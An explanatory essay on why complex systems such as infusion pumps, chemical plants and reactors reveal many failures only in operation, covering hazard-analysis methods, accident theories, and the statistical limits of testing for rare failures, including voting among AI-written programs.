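# Why complex systems reveal most failures only in operation rather than in pre-deployment analysis

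## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

In hazard analysis, engineers work systematically, mostly on paper, to list what can go wrong with a system such as a chemical plant, nuclear reactor or medical device before anyone uses it, and judge how bad each possibility would be. Many safety engineers hold that these lists fall well short, and that people discover most failures of a complex system, one with many interacting parts including software and human operators, only once it is in operation. But Leveson and Thomas (2018) write in *STPA Handbook* that their method of analysis can identify early in development the "unknown unknowns" that engineers previously found only in operations. Which view is right depends largely on what one counts.

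### The basic terms, on one pump

An infusion pump delivers drugs, nutrients or other fluids into a patient's body in controlled amounts. A trained user types in a rate and a duration, and alarms sound for problems such as blocked tubing. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Infusion Pump Software Correction* describes a flaw in software versions up to 5.10.1 of Fresenius Kabi's Ivenix Large Volume Pump. If a user typed a rate with two leading zeros, such as 0010, and the rate exceeded the limits in the pump's drug library, pressing "Back" or "OK" froze the screen and put the pump into an alarm state that only a reboot might clear.

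A flaw in a program is a fault. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) call a fault dormant until it produces an error, which is an incorrect state inside the system. They note that many errors never reach the outside. A failure is an event the user experiences, such as a pump freezing. By their definition, a system also fails when it follows its specification exactly but the specification is wrong.

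A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm if outside conditions are unfavourable. In this case, the hazard is a stopped infusion in a patient who still needs the drug. The amount of harm depends on the drug, the patient's condition and how fast the staff notice, none of which the pump's designers control. An incident is an unwanted event in use, and a near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not, as when a nurse sees the frozen screen at once and fetches another pump. By November 18, 2025, Fresenius Kabi had reported two serious injuries and no deaths from two faults in the same software, the leading-zeros fault and one that overstated or otherwise misreported the remaining battery charge.

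Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, notes that "failure", "error" and "fault" are not used consistently across standards, so one industry may count as a fault what another counts as a failure.

Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have appeared. An earlier fault in the Ivenix pump shows why exposure matters. *Fresenius Kabi Issues Letter About High-Risk Issue With Infusion System Software* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2025) reported that the pump stopped working if someone paused the alarm sound 70 times or more during an alarm condition. A tester who paused it a dozen times would not have seen this failure.

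Calculating a rate from the number of reports also requires a measure of exposure. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010), the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events with infusion pumps from 2005 through 2009, and US healthcare settings had more than two million pumps in 2006. That is very roughly one report per 180 pumps per year. The figure is crude because the reports also cover pumps in patients' homes and users do not report every problem. Hours of infusion would be a better measure of exposure than the number of pumps.

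### Four points of discovery

People can find a problem through analysis, by reasoning about drawings, procedures or program code without running anything. They can find it in testing, when they run the system under conditions they choose. They can also find it in limited use, with a few real users under close watch, or in full use, after general release.

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish static verification, which analyses a system without running it, from dynamic verification, which tests the system by running it. They add that testing every possible input is generally impossible. An analysis or test therefore needs good coverage, their term for how well the situations it examines represent those the system will meet in operation. For example, if testers only type "10", their tests have poor coverage of a hospital where somebody types "0010".

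Real cases do not always fall at a single point. In September 2025 BD (2025), which makes the Alaris pump, widened a recall because the pump performed worse with certain tubing sets than its manual stated, both in flow accuracy and in how soon it signalled a blockage. BD found this after release, but through internal testing, and had received no complaints. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* notice on dropped Ivenix pumps concerns touchscreens that registered random touches or ignored the user, with two serious injuries reported by May 6, 2026. Testing confirmed that a drop or a hard jolt could loosen an internal cable without visible damage. A usable record therefore has to include both when and how people found a problem.

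Testing causes the most confusion in arguments about the claim. Some people group it with operating experience because a test runs the real system and can surprise its designers, while others group it with analysis because both come before release. Below, "analysis" means only work on paper, "operation" means both limited and full use, and testing is a separate category. A problem that first appears in a pre-release test therefore counts as one that the analysts missed, but not as one that operation revealed.

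Whether the claim holds can depend on how testing is classified. Suppose a product has 100 known faults, of which analysts found 30, testers 50 and users 20. The analysts missed 70 per cent of the faults, but operation revealed only 20 per cent. If testing counts as experience, then experience revealed 70 per cent.

### Four methods of analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes back to a 1949 US military procedure (Miller and Lakhani, 2025, *PHAs*). Analysts write down how each part or step can fail and what follows, then score the result. The row below is for "key bounce", in which an infusion pump registers one keystroke as several (FDA, *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems*). The scores are illustrative and range from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

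| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Safeguard | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User types the rate | Pump registers "0" as "00" | 100 mL/hour flows instead of 10 | Key bounce | User checks the screen before starting | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |

The team ranks its rows by the product and works on the highest first. Real scales define each number. In *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, a study at a Sri Lankan teaching hospital, a severity of 1 means that nobody notices the failure, and a 3 means that it may lengthen a hospital stay. Before release, the frequency score is largely a guess. If keys actually bounce often enough to deserve a 4, the product doubles to 60. Khlaaf adds that FMEA targets defects in components and does not cover the behaviour of the whole system. The leading-zeros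 fault required an unusual number format, a rate above the limit and a press of a particular button, so an analyst who works through keypad failures one at a time has little reason to list it.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts with the ways a process could deviate from its intended operation. Miller and Lakhani trace the method to 1963, when three people at Imperial Chemical Industries met over several months to review the design of a phenol plant. A team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to each part of a process, then asks what could cause each deviation, what would follow and what safeguards are in place. For "no flow" in the pump's tubing, the team might identify a clamped line as a cause and ask whether the blockage alarm would sound.

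In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts treat accidents as failures of control, which can occur even when every component works. They first name the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then model the system as a set of control loops, look for control actions that would be unsafe in some context, and write scenarios for how each could happen. With the pump, "stop the infusion" is a correct command when the dose is complete but unsafe when the patient depends on the drug. One scenario would be that the software stops because it cannot handle a number the nurse has typed.

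Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) puts figures on scenarios. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out its use in the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*: analysts compute what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences are. A Level 1 study of a nuclear plant estimates how often accidents would damage the reactor core, and a Level 2 study how often they would release radioactivity. The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* gives the underlying definition, which Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981:

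$$R = \{(S_i, L_i, X_i)\}_c$$

Risk is the complete set of scenarios, each with its likelihood and consequences. Analysts can check the arithmetic for every scenario they list, but they can't tell from the list itself whether one is missing.

### Three meanings of "most failures"

In its plainest form, the claim is that people find most faults after release. Testing this requires a log of when and how every fault was found over a product's whole life, and software projects come closest to keeping such logs. Even a good log omits faults that nobody has yet triggered, and a simple count gives a misspelt label the same weight as a tenfold overdose. Repairs complicate the count further because they can introduce faults that no analysis of the original product could have found. Ivenix version 5.10.2 fixed the leading-zeros fault, but the FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* notice on that version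 reports that it introduced another, a false battery-health reading that could shut the pump down unless someone plugged it in.

A stronger version concerns risk. It holds that most of the risk left when a system first enters use comes from scenarios that analysts omitted or rated far too low. Let *p* be a scenario's true probability, *q* the probability that analysts gave it (zero if they left it out) and *x* the harm it would do. The share of the risk that the analysis failed to capture is then

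$$U = \frac{\sum_i \max(p_i - q_i,\,0)\,x_i}{\sum_i p_i x_i}$$

and "most" means that *U* exceeds one half. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but accident rates over a known exposure give an estimate of the total. If analysts calculated one accident in 1,000 flights and the real rate is one in 100, at least nine-tenths of the risk lay outside their calculation, assuming equally bad accidents. Any actual risk above twice the calculated figure is enough to push *U* past one half.

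Matching totals are weaker evidence, because overestimating the risk of one scenario can offset the omission of another. Analysts also have to trace accidents to particular scenarios. The data should come from early in the system's life. Engineers remove faults as they find them in use, so a lifetime average understates the risk on the first flights or to the first patients.

Finally, the claim can mean that pre-deployment analysis missed most serious accidents. Testing this requires comparing the hazard analysis as it stood before each accident with the investigation report written afterward. The result depends on how closely the two must match. Almost any analysis of an infusion pump would include "Patient receives too much drug", but it might not include a zero key that registers twice when pressed once.

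Miller and Lakhani observe that an incident may mean that the team never identified the hazard, or that a safeguard the team counted on failed or was no real safeguard. In the safeguard cases, the analysis covered the accident, but the team trusted the safeguard too much. Miller and Lakhani also describe teams that dismiss severe scenarios as "double jeopardy", reasoning that several independent failures would have to coincide. An investigator has to decide whether a scenario that someone raised in the meeting but the team dismissed counts as absent from the analysis.

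One of these versions can easily be true of a system while another is false. Analysts and testers might find 95 of its 100 faults before release, and one of the remaining five might account for most of the risk.

### The selection problem

When analysts find a hazard early, engineers usually design it out, so it never causes a failure. Suppose one team of analysts finds 95 of a system's 100 hazards, another team finds only five, and engineers remove every hazard found. In both cases, anyone who checks the failures in use against the analysis will find that the analysts missed the hazard behind every failure. The first team is much better at finding hazards, but the difference appears only in how many failures occur for a given amount of use.

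*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a fertilizer plant where an experienced HAZOP team produced 436 actions before startup. A hydrogen fire later exposed a requirement the team had missed, concerning the cutoff of a gas supply valve when one of the plant's units tripped. Neither the fire nor the number of actions shows how well the HAZOP worked, since nobody knows how many of those actions prevented anything, and a single fire can do more damage than hundreds of lesser faults. Leveson, who developed STPA, uses the case to argue that HAZOP has gaps. The case shows that such gaps exist but not how common they are, because the researchers chose a plant where something had already gone wrong.

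Selection affects the risk version too. If a system has nine units of known risk and one unit of unknown risk, and engineers cut the known risk to half a unit, the unknown share rises from 10 per cent to 67 per cent although analysts have overlooked nothing new. A high value of *U* is therefore a poor measure of the analysts' work, but it is still a good indication that most of the remaining risk is unknown.

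Records of use also omit some failures, which makes the pre-deployment analysis look better than it was. *FDA Updates BD Alaris Infusion Set Recall, Warns of Worse Pump Performance* (2026) reports the agency's warning that, with BD's tubing sets, users may not recognise the pump as the cause of a change in a patient's condition. BD had reported no serious injuries or deaths by August 19, 2026, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because staff may blame the patient's illness for harm the pump caused.

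One way around the problem is to give analysts a design whose later failures are on record, withhold that record, and count how many of the failures they list. Researchers did this at the fertilizer plant, where a separate team applied STPA. But such a trial can be unfair to HAZOP, the older method. If the recorded failures are those an earlier HAZOP missed, HAZOP automatically scores zero on them, and the test excludes the hazards that HAZOP caught and engineers then removed.

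## Why interactions and changing conditions escape analysis

Analysts using FMEA and HAZOP examine a system one part at a time, as it appears on the design drawings. Some accident theorists object that the worst problems come from how the parts interact, and others that a system in use soon stops matching its drawings.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His *Accidents, Normal* starts from the premise that everything in a system can fail, including its design, procedures and operators, so engineers add backups and alarms. Occasionally, though, two or more small failures interact in a way no designer anticipated and together defeat these safeguards.

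Two properties make this likely, high interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another along paths that people did not plan or cannot see. If a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, for example, trouble in one stage can surface in the other. On an assembly line, by contrast, a failure in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with one near the end. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so operators cannot delay or reorder steps, and the only substitutes are those the designers provided.

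Complexity makes a sequence of failures hard to foresee, and tight coupling makes it hard to stop. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can usually stand in for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled because damage from a break spreads at once, but it is simple enough that people understand what is happening. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow calls accidents in such a system "normal" because the possibility of an accident is built into the system, even if accidents are rare.

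Four things failed at Three Mile Island. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. According to Perrow, operators could easily have handled any one of these failures alone. In combination, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. An FMEA team could have listed all four failures without foreseeing the accident that their combination caused.

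### How fast combinations multiply

Suppose a plant has 50 conditions that are each either on or off, such as whether a valve is open or a pump is under repair. The number of different groups of *k* conditions is

$$\binom{50}{k} = \frac{50!}{k!\,(50-k)!}$$

and the number of possible states of the whole plant is 2⁵⁰. In *HAZOP*, Pasman and Rogers note that brainstorming is so tiring that the usual advice is to hold only one half-day session a day. The last column assumes four-hour sessions and one minute per item.

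| What the team reviews | Number of items | Half-day sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Single conditions | 50 | less than 1 |
| Pairs | 1,225 | 5 |
| Triples | 19,600 | 82 |
| Groups of six | 15,890,700 | about 66,000 |
| All on/off combinations | 1,125,899,906,842,624 | about 4.7 trillion |

Checking every group of six conditions would take about 265 years of working days. A computer that checked a million combinations a second would need 36 years to check every combination of the 50 conditions, and adding a 51st would double that time. These figures don't account for the order in which things happen.

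Chains of six design parameters occur in practice. *Combating System-Level Quality Problems in Complex Product Development* (Whitney, 2007) reports on interviews with managers and supervisors at Boeing, Ford and United Technologies, which owned the jet-engine maker Pratt & Whitney. At Pratt & Whitney, six to eight parameters often lay between an early decision, such as the number of rows of compressor blades, and the problem it caused. Only a few employees knew a whole chain.

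Most of these combinations are harmless, so their number alone overstates the problem. Recognising the few that matter is harder than listing them all. Computers can produce candidate scenarios in bulk, but Pasman and Rogers note that the developers of one automated HAZOP program reported only about 10 to 30 per cent of its scenarios to be correct and useful. They add that other developers claim much better results.

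Engineers can also design the plant so that there are fewer combinations to check. If they divide the 50 conditions into five groups of ten that cannot affect one another, each group has 1,024 combinations and the plant has 5,120 instead of a quadrillion. Air traffic control works somewhat like this. Its designers split the airspace into sectors and flight phases with few, tightly controlled points of contact, as *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes.

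Teams that dismiss severe scenarios as "double jeopardy" can badly miscalculate their probability. If six conditions are each present 10 per cent of the time, multiplying the probabilities gives a one-in-a-million chance that all six coincide. Whitney calls this a common mistake, because the calculation assumes that the conditions are independent when they may be linked. For instance, pilots who run through a checklist from memory are 40 per cent more likely than others to also make more serious errors.

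The effect can be large. Suppose that one site in ten is badly run and has each of the six conditions half the time, while the other sites have them rarely enough to keep the overall frequency of each at 10 per cent. All six conditions then coincide about one time in 640. The analysts listed this scenario, but their estimate of one in a million is more than 1,500 times too low.

### Accidents in which every part works

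In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) argues that an accident can happen without any component failing, whereas the accidents Perrow describes start with failures. As the spacecraft Mars Polar Lander descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced brief false signals, which was normal for that equipment. The software interpreted the signals as a landing, as specified, and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements. Leveson calls this a component-interaction accident, to distinguish it from one that begins when a part breaks.

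The lander as a whole did fail by the broader definition that Avižienis and colleagues use, because its specification was wrong. But a team listing the ways each part could break has no obvious reason to include a leg that unfolds correctly. The team might still have found the problem through an entry such as "touchdown signal arrives early", so analysis by parts makes this kind of accident easy to miss, but not impossible to find.

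Making parts more reliable does not prevent failures caused by interactions or changing conditions, because reliability only measures how consistently something meets its requirements. A chemical plant can meet every production target while poisoning its neighbours. Leveson and colleagues point out that reactors of the Chernobyl design have a calculated mean time between failures of 10,000 years.

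Leveson argues that accidents caused by interactions between components are becoming more common as designs grow more complex, particularly with software. This does not necessarily mean that they are the majority, and in 2026 Leveson still accepted that many losses result from component failures.

### Drift and latent faults

Even a perfect analysis describes a system at one moment. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes daily work as movement within three boundaries: the company goes broke past the first, the workload becomes unbearable past the second, and the work stops being safe past the third. Managers push away from the first boundary and workers from the second, and both pushes move the work towards the third, while safety campaigns push the other way. People keep trying small variations to save time or money, and those that help tend to stick.

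Written procedures do not keep work from changing. Rasmussen argues that people who write an instruction usually consider one task in isolation, while the person who carries it out has several tasks under way at once. Workers therefore almost never follow rules to the letter, and civil servants can stage a strike just by following them exactly. A hazard analysis that relies on a procedure as a safeguard may be correct when the plant opens but wrong three years later, even though no one decided to abandon the procedure.

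No one person can easily see how far a system has moved towards danger. Rasmussen describes how the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open. Decisions by the people responsible for ship design, cargo, passengers and schedules contributed to the accident, and each of them was trying to save money or time in their own area. Rasmussen sees the same migration towards danger in the court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl.

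These cases have the same selection problem as the fertilizer plant, since all of them ended in disaster. Nearly every company is under pressure to cut costs, and most never have a disaster, but as Perrow notes, nobody investigates the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Drift convincingly explains how an analysis goes out of date, but it is a much weaker way to predict which plant will have an accident.

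In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook argues that complex systems always contain faults and run as "broken systems", kept going by backups and by staff who work around the defects. No single fault is enough to cause a catastrophe, so people treat each one as minor. The mix of faults also keeps changing as equipment wears out, staff leave and repairs introduce new defects.

Cook's text is a short treatise without data, but arithmetic supports its claim. If each of the plant's 50 conditions is out of order 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the plant has five faults on an average day and none on about two days a year. More than two million different sets of five faults are possible. If each condition is out of order only 1 per cent of the time, however, the plant is fault-free on about 60 per cent of days, so whether faults are "always" present depends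 on how well people maintain the plant and what they count as a fault.

If Cook is right, investigators would find faults on any day, with or without an accident. Finding a fault after an accident is therefore not enough to show that an analyst should have foreseen the accident.

### The high-reliability reply

Some organisations run dangerous, complicated operations for decades with very few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began studying them at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s, and Karl Weick soon joined, as Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. Their best-known cases were air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers.

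Weick and colleagues later identified five habits of high-reliability organisations, which Whitney summarises. Members worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations, watch operations closely, prepare to recover from errors as well as prevent them, and let whoever knows most make the decision. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing.

This school disputes Perrow's conclusion that accidents are inevitable, but its researchers still assume that planning, including hazard analysis, will miss things. They credit the good safety record to people who notice trouble early. If they are right, operation reveals many failures that never become accidents and so never appear in accident statistics.

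Leveson and colleagues object that the researchers picked organisations with good records and credited their habits for those records, without showing that organisations with poor records lacked those habits. The cases were also unusually favourable. By La Porte's own account, staff knew almost everything technical about their work, and the technology changed slowly. The aircraft carriers were at peace and could cancel flights in bad weather with little disruption. An aborted landing at sea is nearly always safe, but at busy airports, planes that aborted landings have come too close to others taking off on a crossing runway.

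### Can anyone measure complexity and coupling?

Perrow placed whole industries on a chart, with complexity on one axis and coupling on the other. Leveson and colleagues found that the chart matched accident records poorly. Perrow puts nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most dangerous corner, yet by 2009 no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident, and airlines had a remarkably low accident rate. Mining sits fairly low on the chart but has a terrible accident history. They also cite refineries and chemical plants as dangerous examples of "manufacturing", which Perrow rates as low-risk. This criticism is unfair, because Perrow lists chemical plants separately as complex and tightly coupled.

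Accident rates are not a good test of a theory about which accidents people can foresee, because many workers can die in a mine in ways that everyone understands.

The definitions are a more serious weakness. Perrow gives long lists of features but no scale. In a passage that Leveson and colleagues quote, he concedes that he may have judged an industry's complexity partly by how often it had accidents. They add that, under his definitions, a "system accident" differs from an ordinary chain of failures only in that nobody anticipated the interaction. That makes it true by definition that analysts did not foresee system accidents.

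The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) applies a different standard, explaining Perrow's complexity as a situation in which no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action. A team of analysts with six months to study the drawings might still foresee them.

Perrow's theory also gives little support to the claim that *most* accidents escape analysis. He describes accidents from component failures as "vastly more frequent" than system accidents, and as preventable. He does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as system accidents, because in each case designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. A hazard analysis would not necessarily have listed those mistakes, but the fact that they were avoidable suggests that they could have been foreseen.

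### Unforeseeable or only unforeseen

Leveson told Whitney that nobody will ever think of all the scenarios in a complex system, and that instead of trying, analysts should identify the hazards and make sure the system prevents them. In air traffic control, one hazard is two aircraft on a collision course. The software can check every new flight path for a conflict, so nobody has to list the chains of events that could lead to one. Working from hazards avoids much of the combinatorial problem, since a system with a quadrillion states may have only a dozen hazards. STPA, whose trials are discussed later, is based on the same reasoning.

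A 2014 explosion at a chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, shows both the strength and the limits of this view. Shell's designers and operators believed that a heated liquid, ethylbenzene, could not react with the catalyst in the reactor. Tests had once shown this to be true, but Leveson reports that the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody tested it again. Similar incidents had already occurred at other Shell plants without an explosion. Leveson recommends writing down the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and watching for changes that undermine them.

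Writing down the assumption about the catalyst would have been a sensible precaution, and in this sense the accident looks foreseeable. But the written assumption would only have given Shell something to check. Someone still had to run a new test or read the reports from the other plants to learn that the catalyst had become dangerous, so that knowledge would have come from testing or operation. The assumption that mattered is also easier to pick out after the explosion than it was before, when it was one of many.

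Pasman and Rogers accept Leveson's argument that safety depends on the whole system, but they still call scenario identification an "Achilles heel" of risk assessment. They want plants to learn from near misses and process upsets in order to find both scenarios that the HAZOP team overlooked and ones that did not exist when the team met.

### What engineers in three companies reported

In the early 2000s, Whitney interviewed people who develop complicated products about quality problems rather than accidents. They agreed that there was no sure remedy for problems that arise between parts. Products at Boeing, Pratt & Whitney, the lift maker Otis and a fuel-cell business had so many possible internal states that new ones inevitably appeared in operation. These interviews are good support for the claim that some failures, though not necessarily most, appear only in operation.

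Testing revealed much of what paper analysis missed before the systems went into operation. Pratt & Whitney's simulations could predict an engine's fuel consumption to within about 2 per cent, which was not close enough to guarantee what the contract promised. The components affected one another so strongly that testing them separately was not enough either, and only a test of the complete engine could show whether it met the contract. Ford could test many production-ready prototypes before it sold a car, an advantage that Boeing and Otis lacked.

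Failure to follow existing procedures was the most common cause of what Pratt & Whitney called "design escapes", problems that slip through the design process. This is the most awkward finding for the theorists, because these escapes happened when someone skipped a procedure, not because of interactions that nobody could have foreseen. Whitney gives no counts, so even the most common cause could account for well under half of the escapes.

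Rasmussen expects people under pressure to depart from procedures. If he is right, an engineering department can drift away from its procedures just as a ferry company can, and anyone predicting what a hazard analysis will catch has to allow for the steps that the team doing it will skip.

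## How much testing can show about rare failures

At the companies Whitney studied, tests of complete products caught problems that paper analysis had missed. But tests are short compared with a product's life. A failure that happens about once in a million hours will probably not appear in a 1,000-hour test, however careful the testers are.

### The 3/p rule

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and one trial does not affect the next. A trial might be a flight, an infusion or an emergency shutdown. The chance that *n* trials in a row all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers may claim 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below *p* if a system that failed with probability *p* would have had at most a one-in-20 chance of passing their test. They therefore need

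$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Showing that a pump freezes in fewer than one in 1,000 infusions takes about 3,000 infusions without a freeze. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 infusions would go undetected in about three out of four tests of that length.

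For a system that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of trials. Ladkin (2005) explains in *Taking Software Seriously* that developers of the most critical aircraft software must demonstrate a rate of at most one dangerous failure per billion hours. By the 3/*p* rule, that takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one unit.

Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, made this case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A single unit that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. If 10,000 units were tested at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear, and they note that cost rarely allows more than ten units.

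Reliability growth models predict a program's failure rate from how much it has improved as testers removed faults. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would reach the target. But each fault is rarer than the one before, and finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

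Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same limit in 1993 using Bayesian statistics, which updates an initial degree of belief as evidence comes in. In Ladkin's summary, a test can leave someone confident that software fails less than once in a million hours only if they were about that confident before the test. Ladkin doubts that anyone can justify such confidence beforehand, since the best developers he knew of still left about one fault in every 25,000 lines of code.

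A formula from Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, shows how little a clean test promises. Take an observer who starts out thinking every failure probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. After *n* clean trials, this observer's probability that the next *m* will also be clean is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the chance that the next 10,000 will also be free of failures is only about 50 per cent, and the chance that the next billion will be is about one in 100,000.

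### Many faults that each appear rarely

In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published an analysis of the design faults that customers had reported in the company's software from 1975 through 1980. According to Ladkin, a third of the reports concerned faults that would each cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months of operation, or 5,000 years on one machine. A tester would have been extremely unlikely to find any particular one of these faults, but customers found them because together they ran so many machines.

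Suppose a product has 1,000 faults, and use triggers each of them about once in a million hours. A 10,000-hour test has a 1 per cent chance of triggering any given fault, so it finds about ten. Repairing these ten increases the average time between failures only from 1,000 hours to 1,010. A fleet that runs for 100 million hours triggers each fault about 100 times and so reveals practically all of them.

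The result is very different if a few faults appear often and the rest hardly ever:

| | Equal rates | Unequal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 1,000, each once per million hours | 10, each once per 1,000 hours; 990, each once per 100 million hours |
| Average time between failures before the test | 1,000 hours | 100 hours |
| Faults found in a 10,000-hour test | about 10 | about 10 |
| Fall in the failure rate after repairs | 1% | 99.9% |
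| Further faults found in 100 million hours of use | about 990 | about 630 |

In both columns, people find most of the faults during use. In the right-hand column, however, the test removed nearly all the failures, so the remaining faults matter only if some of them do exceptional harm. The same arithmetic determines how many miles a driverless car must drive before people can judge it, and what a small first release can reveal.

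Adams's data resemble the right-hand column more than the figure of one third suggests. He found that most of the benefit from installing repairs in advance came from relatively few, frequently triggered faults, which users found early in the software's life. Ladkin concludes from the same data that testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures, but this treats a share of reports as a share of failures. A fault that causes a failure every week need not generate a new report each time. Adams's work is good evidence that operation reveals many faults that testing misses, but weaker evidence that those faults cause most failures.

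### Voting among several programs

Engineers protect against hardware failures by installing duplicates, since two well-separated processors are unlikely to break at the same time. Some have tried a similar approach with software. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system acts on the answer that the majority give.

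If the programs fail independently, this seems to escape the testing limit. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each of three programs fails once in a million executions. Two of them must fail together to outvote the third, and the chance of that is

$$3p^2 - 2p^3 \approx 3 \times 10^{-12}$$

If the programs failed independently, testers could establish that each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing per execution, then calculate the chance of a system failure. At one execution a second, that chance would be about one in 100 million within an hour. If the failures were not independent, it could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

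To find out whether two programs fail independently, testers have to see how often they fail together, and joint failures are as rare as the system failures the testers wanted to avoid waiting for. Suppose that each program fails once in 100,000 hours and that both fail together once in 10 million hours, about a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A test lasting a century would most likely show no joint failures, and the testers might well conclude that the programs were independent.

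John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-interception program without communicating, and the researchers ran each on a million random inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Two or more of their 48 programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They computed the circle through three points, but the specification called for the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes different.

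Voting still helped. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, groups of three failed on 131, and more than two-thirds of the groups never failed. But based on Ron and colleagues' figures, the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, close to the worst group's 419. Voting had removed the scattered errors but not the shared misunderstanding. Even a million inputs without a failure only show, by the 3/*p* rule, that the failure probability is below about three in a million.

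*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports that voting among five AI-written programs raised the share of 224 programming problems solved without error from 88 to 91 per cent. This was only 44 per cent of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same AI model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible gain. Several programs are often better than one, but because their failures are not independent, multiplying their failure rates together cannot replace testing.

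### Tests have to resemble use

All of these calculations assume that each kind of input comes up as often in testing as in real use. Suppose one real input in 1,000 is a kind that testers never try, and the system always fails on it. A billion tests without a failure would seem to support a failure rate below three in a billion, when the true rate is one in 1,000. The leading-zeros fault in the Ivenix pump was of this kind.

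Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, lists further conditions in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. The test hardware must behave like the hardware in the field, and testers need an "oracle", a reliable way to tell whether each answer is right. The oracle can limit the speed of testing. Ashmore's setup could run a control program about a million times a second on each processor core but check only 320 answers a second. Ashmore also leaves out mistakes in the requirements and interactions between software and people, which cause many of the accidents that Leveson and Rasmussen worry about.

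Developers can make tests more realistic by replaying records of past use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tests this approach for AI language models, using a sample of real user traffic to predict how often a new model would misbehave in various ways after release. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is a strong result, but when behaviours range from common to very rare, the correlation can be high even if individual predictions are off by a large factor.

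Replay's advantage was clearest for categories of misbehaviour whose rate had changed at least 1.5-fold since the previous model. It predicted the new rate better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts in all four of these categories where the researchers could compare the two methods, but in only two of five categories with smaller changes. In most of these more stable categories, assuming that the old model's rate would continue also worked better than replay. Recorded traffic also cannot include the new ways people will use a model because it can do more.

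### Targets that testing can reach

Many systems don't need to be as reliable as flight-control software. Littlewood and Wright describe software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, which was allowed at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The target could be this modest because the plant had other defences, including a simpler backup system without software. For 99 per cent confidence, the constant in the rule rises from 3 to 4.6, so the software had to pass 4,603 simulated emergencies in a row, and the utility agreed to run 5,000.

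If the software fails during the test, engineers have to repair it and test again. Repeating the same test would be too lenient, because even a bad system will pass if it gets enough attempts. Under one of Littlewood and Wright's rules, if the software fails on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version must handle another 5,635 demands without failing. If the first failure comes after demand 2,033, the second test can be shorter than the first. The rule assumes that the repair adds no new fault, but the repair to the Ivenix pump added one.

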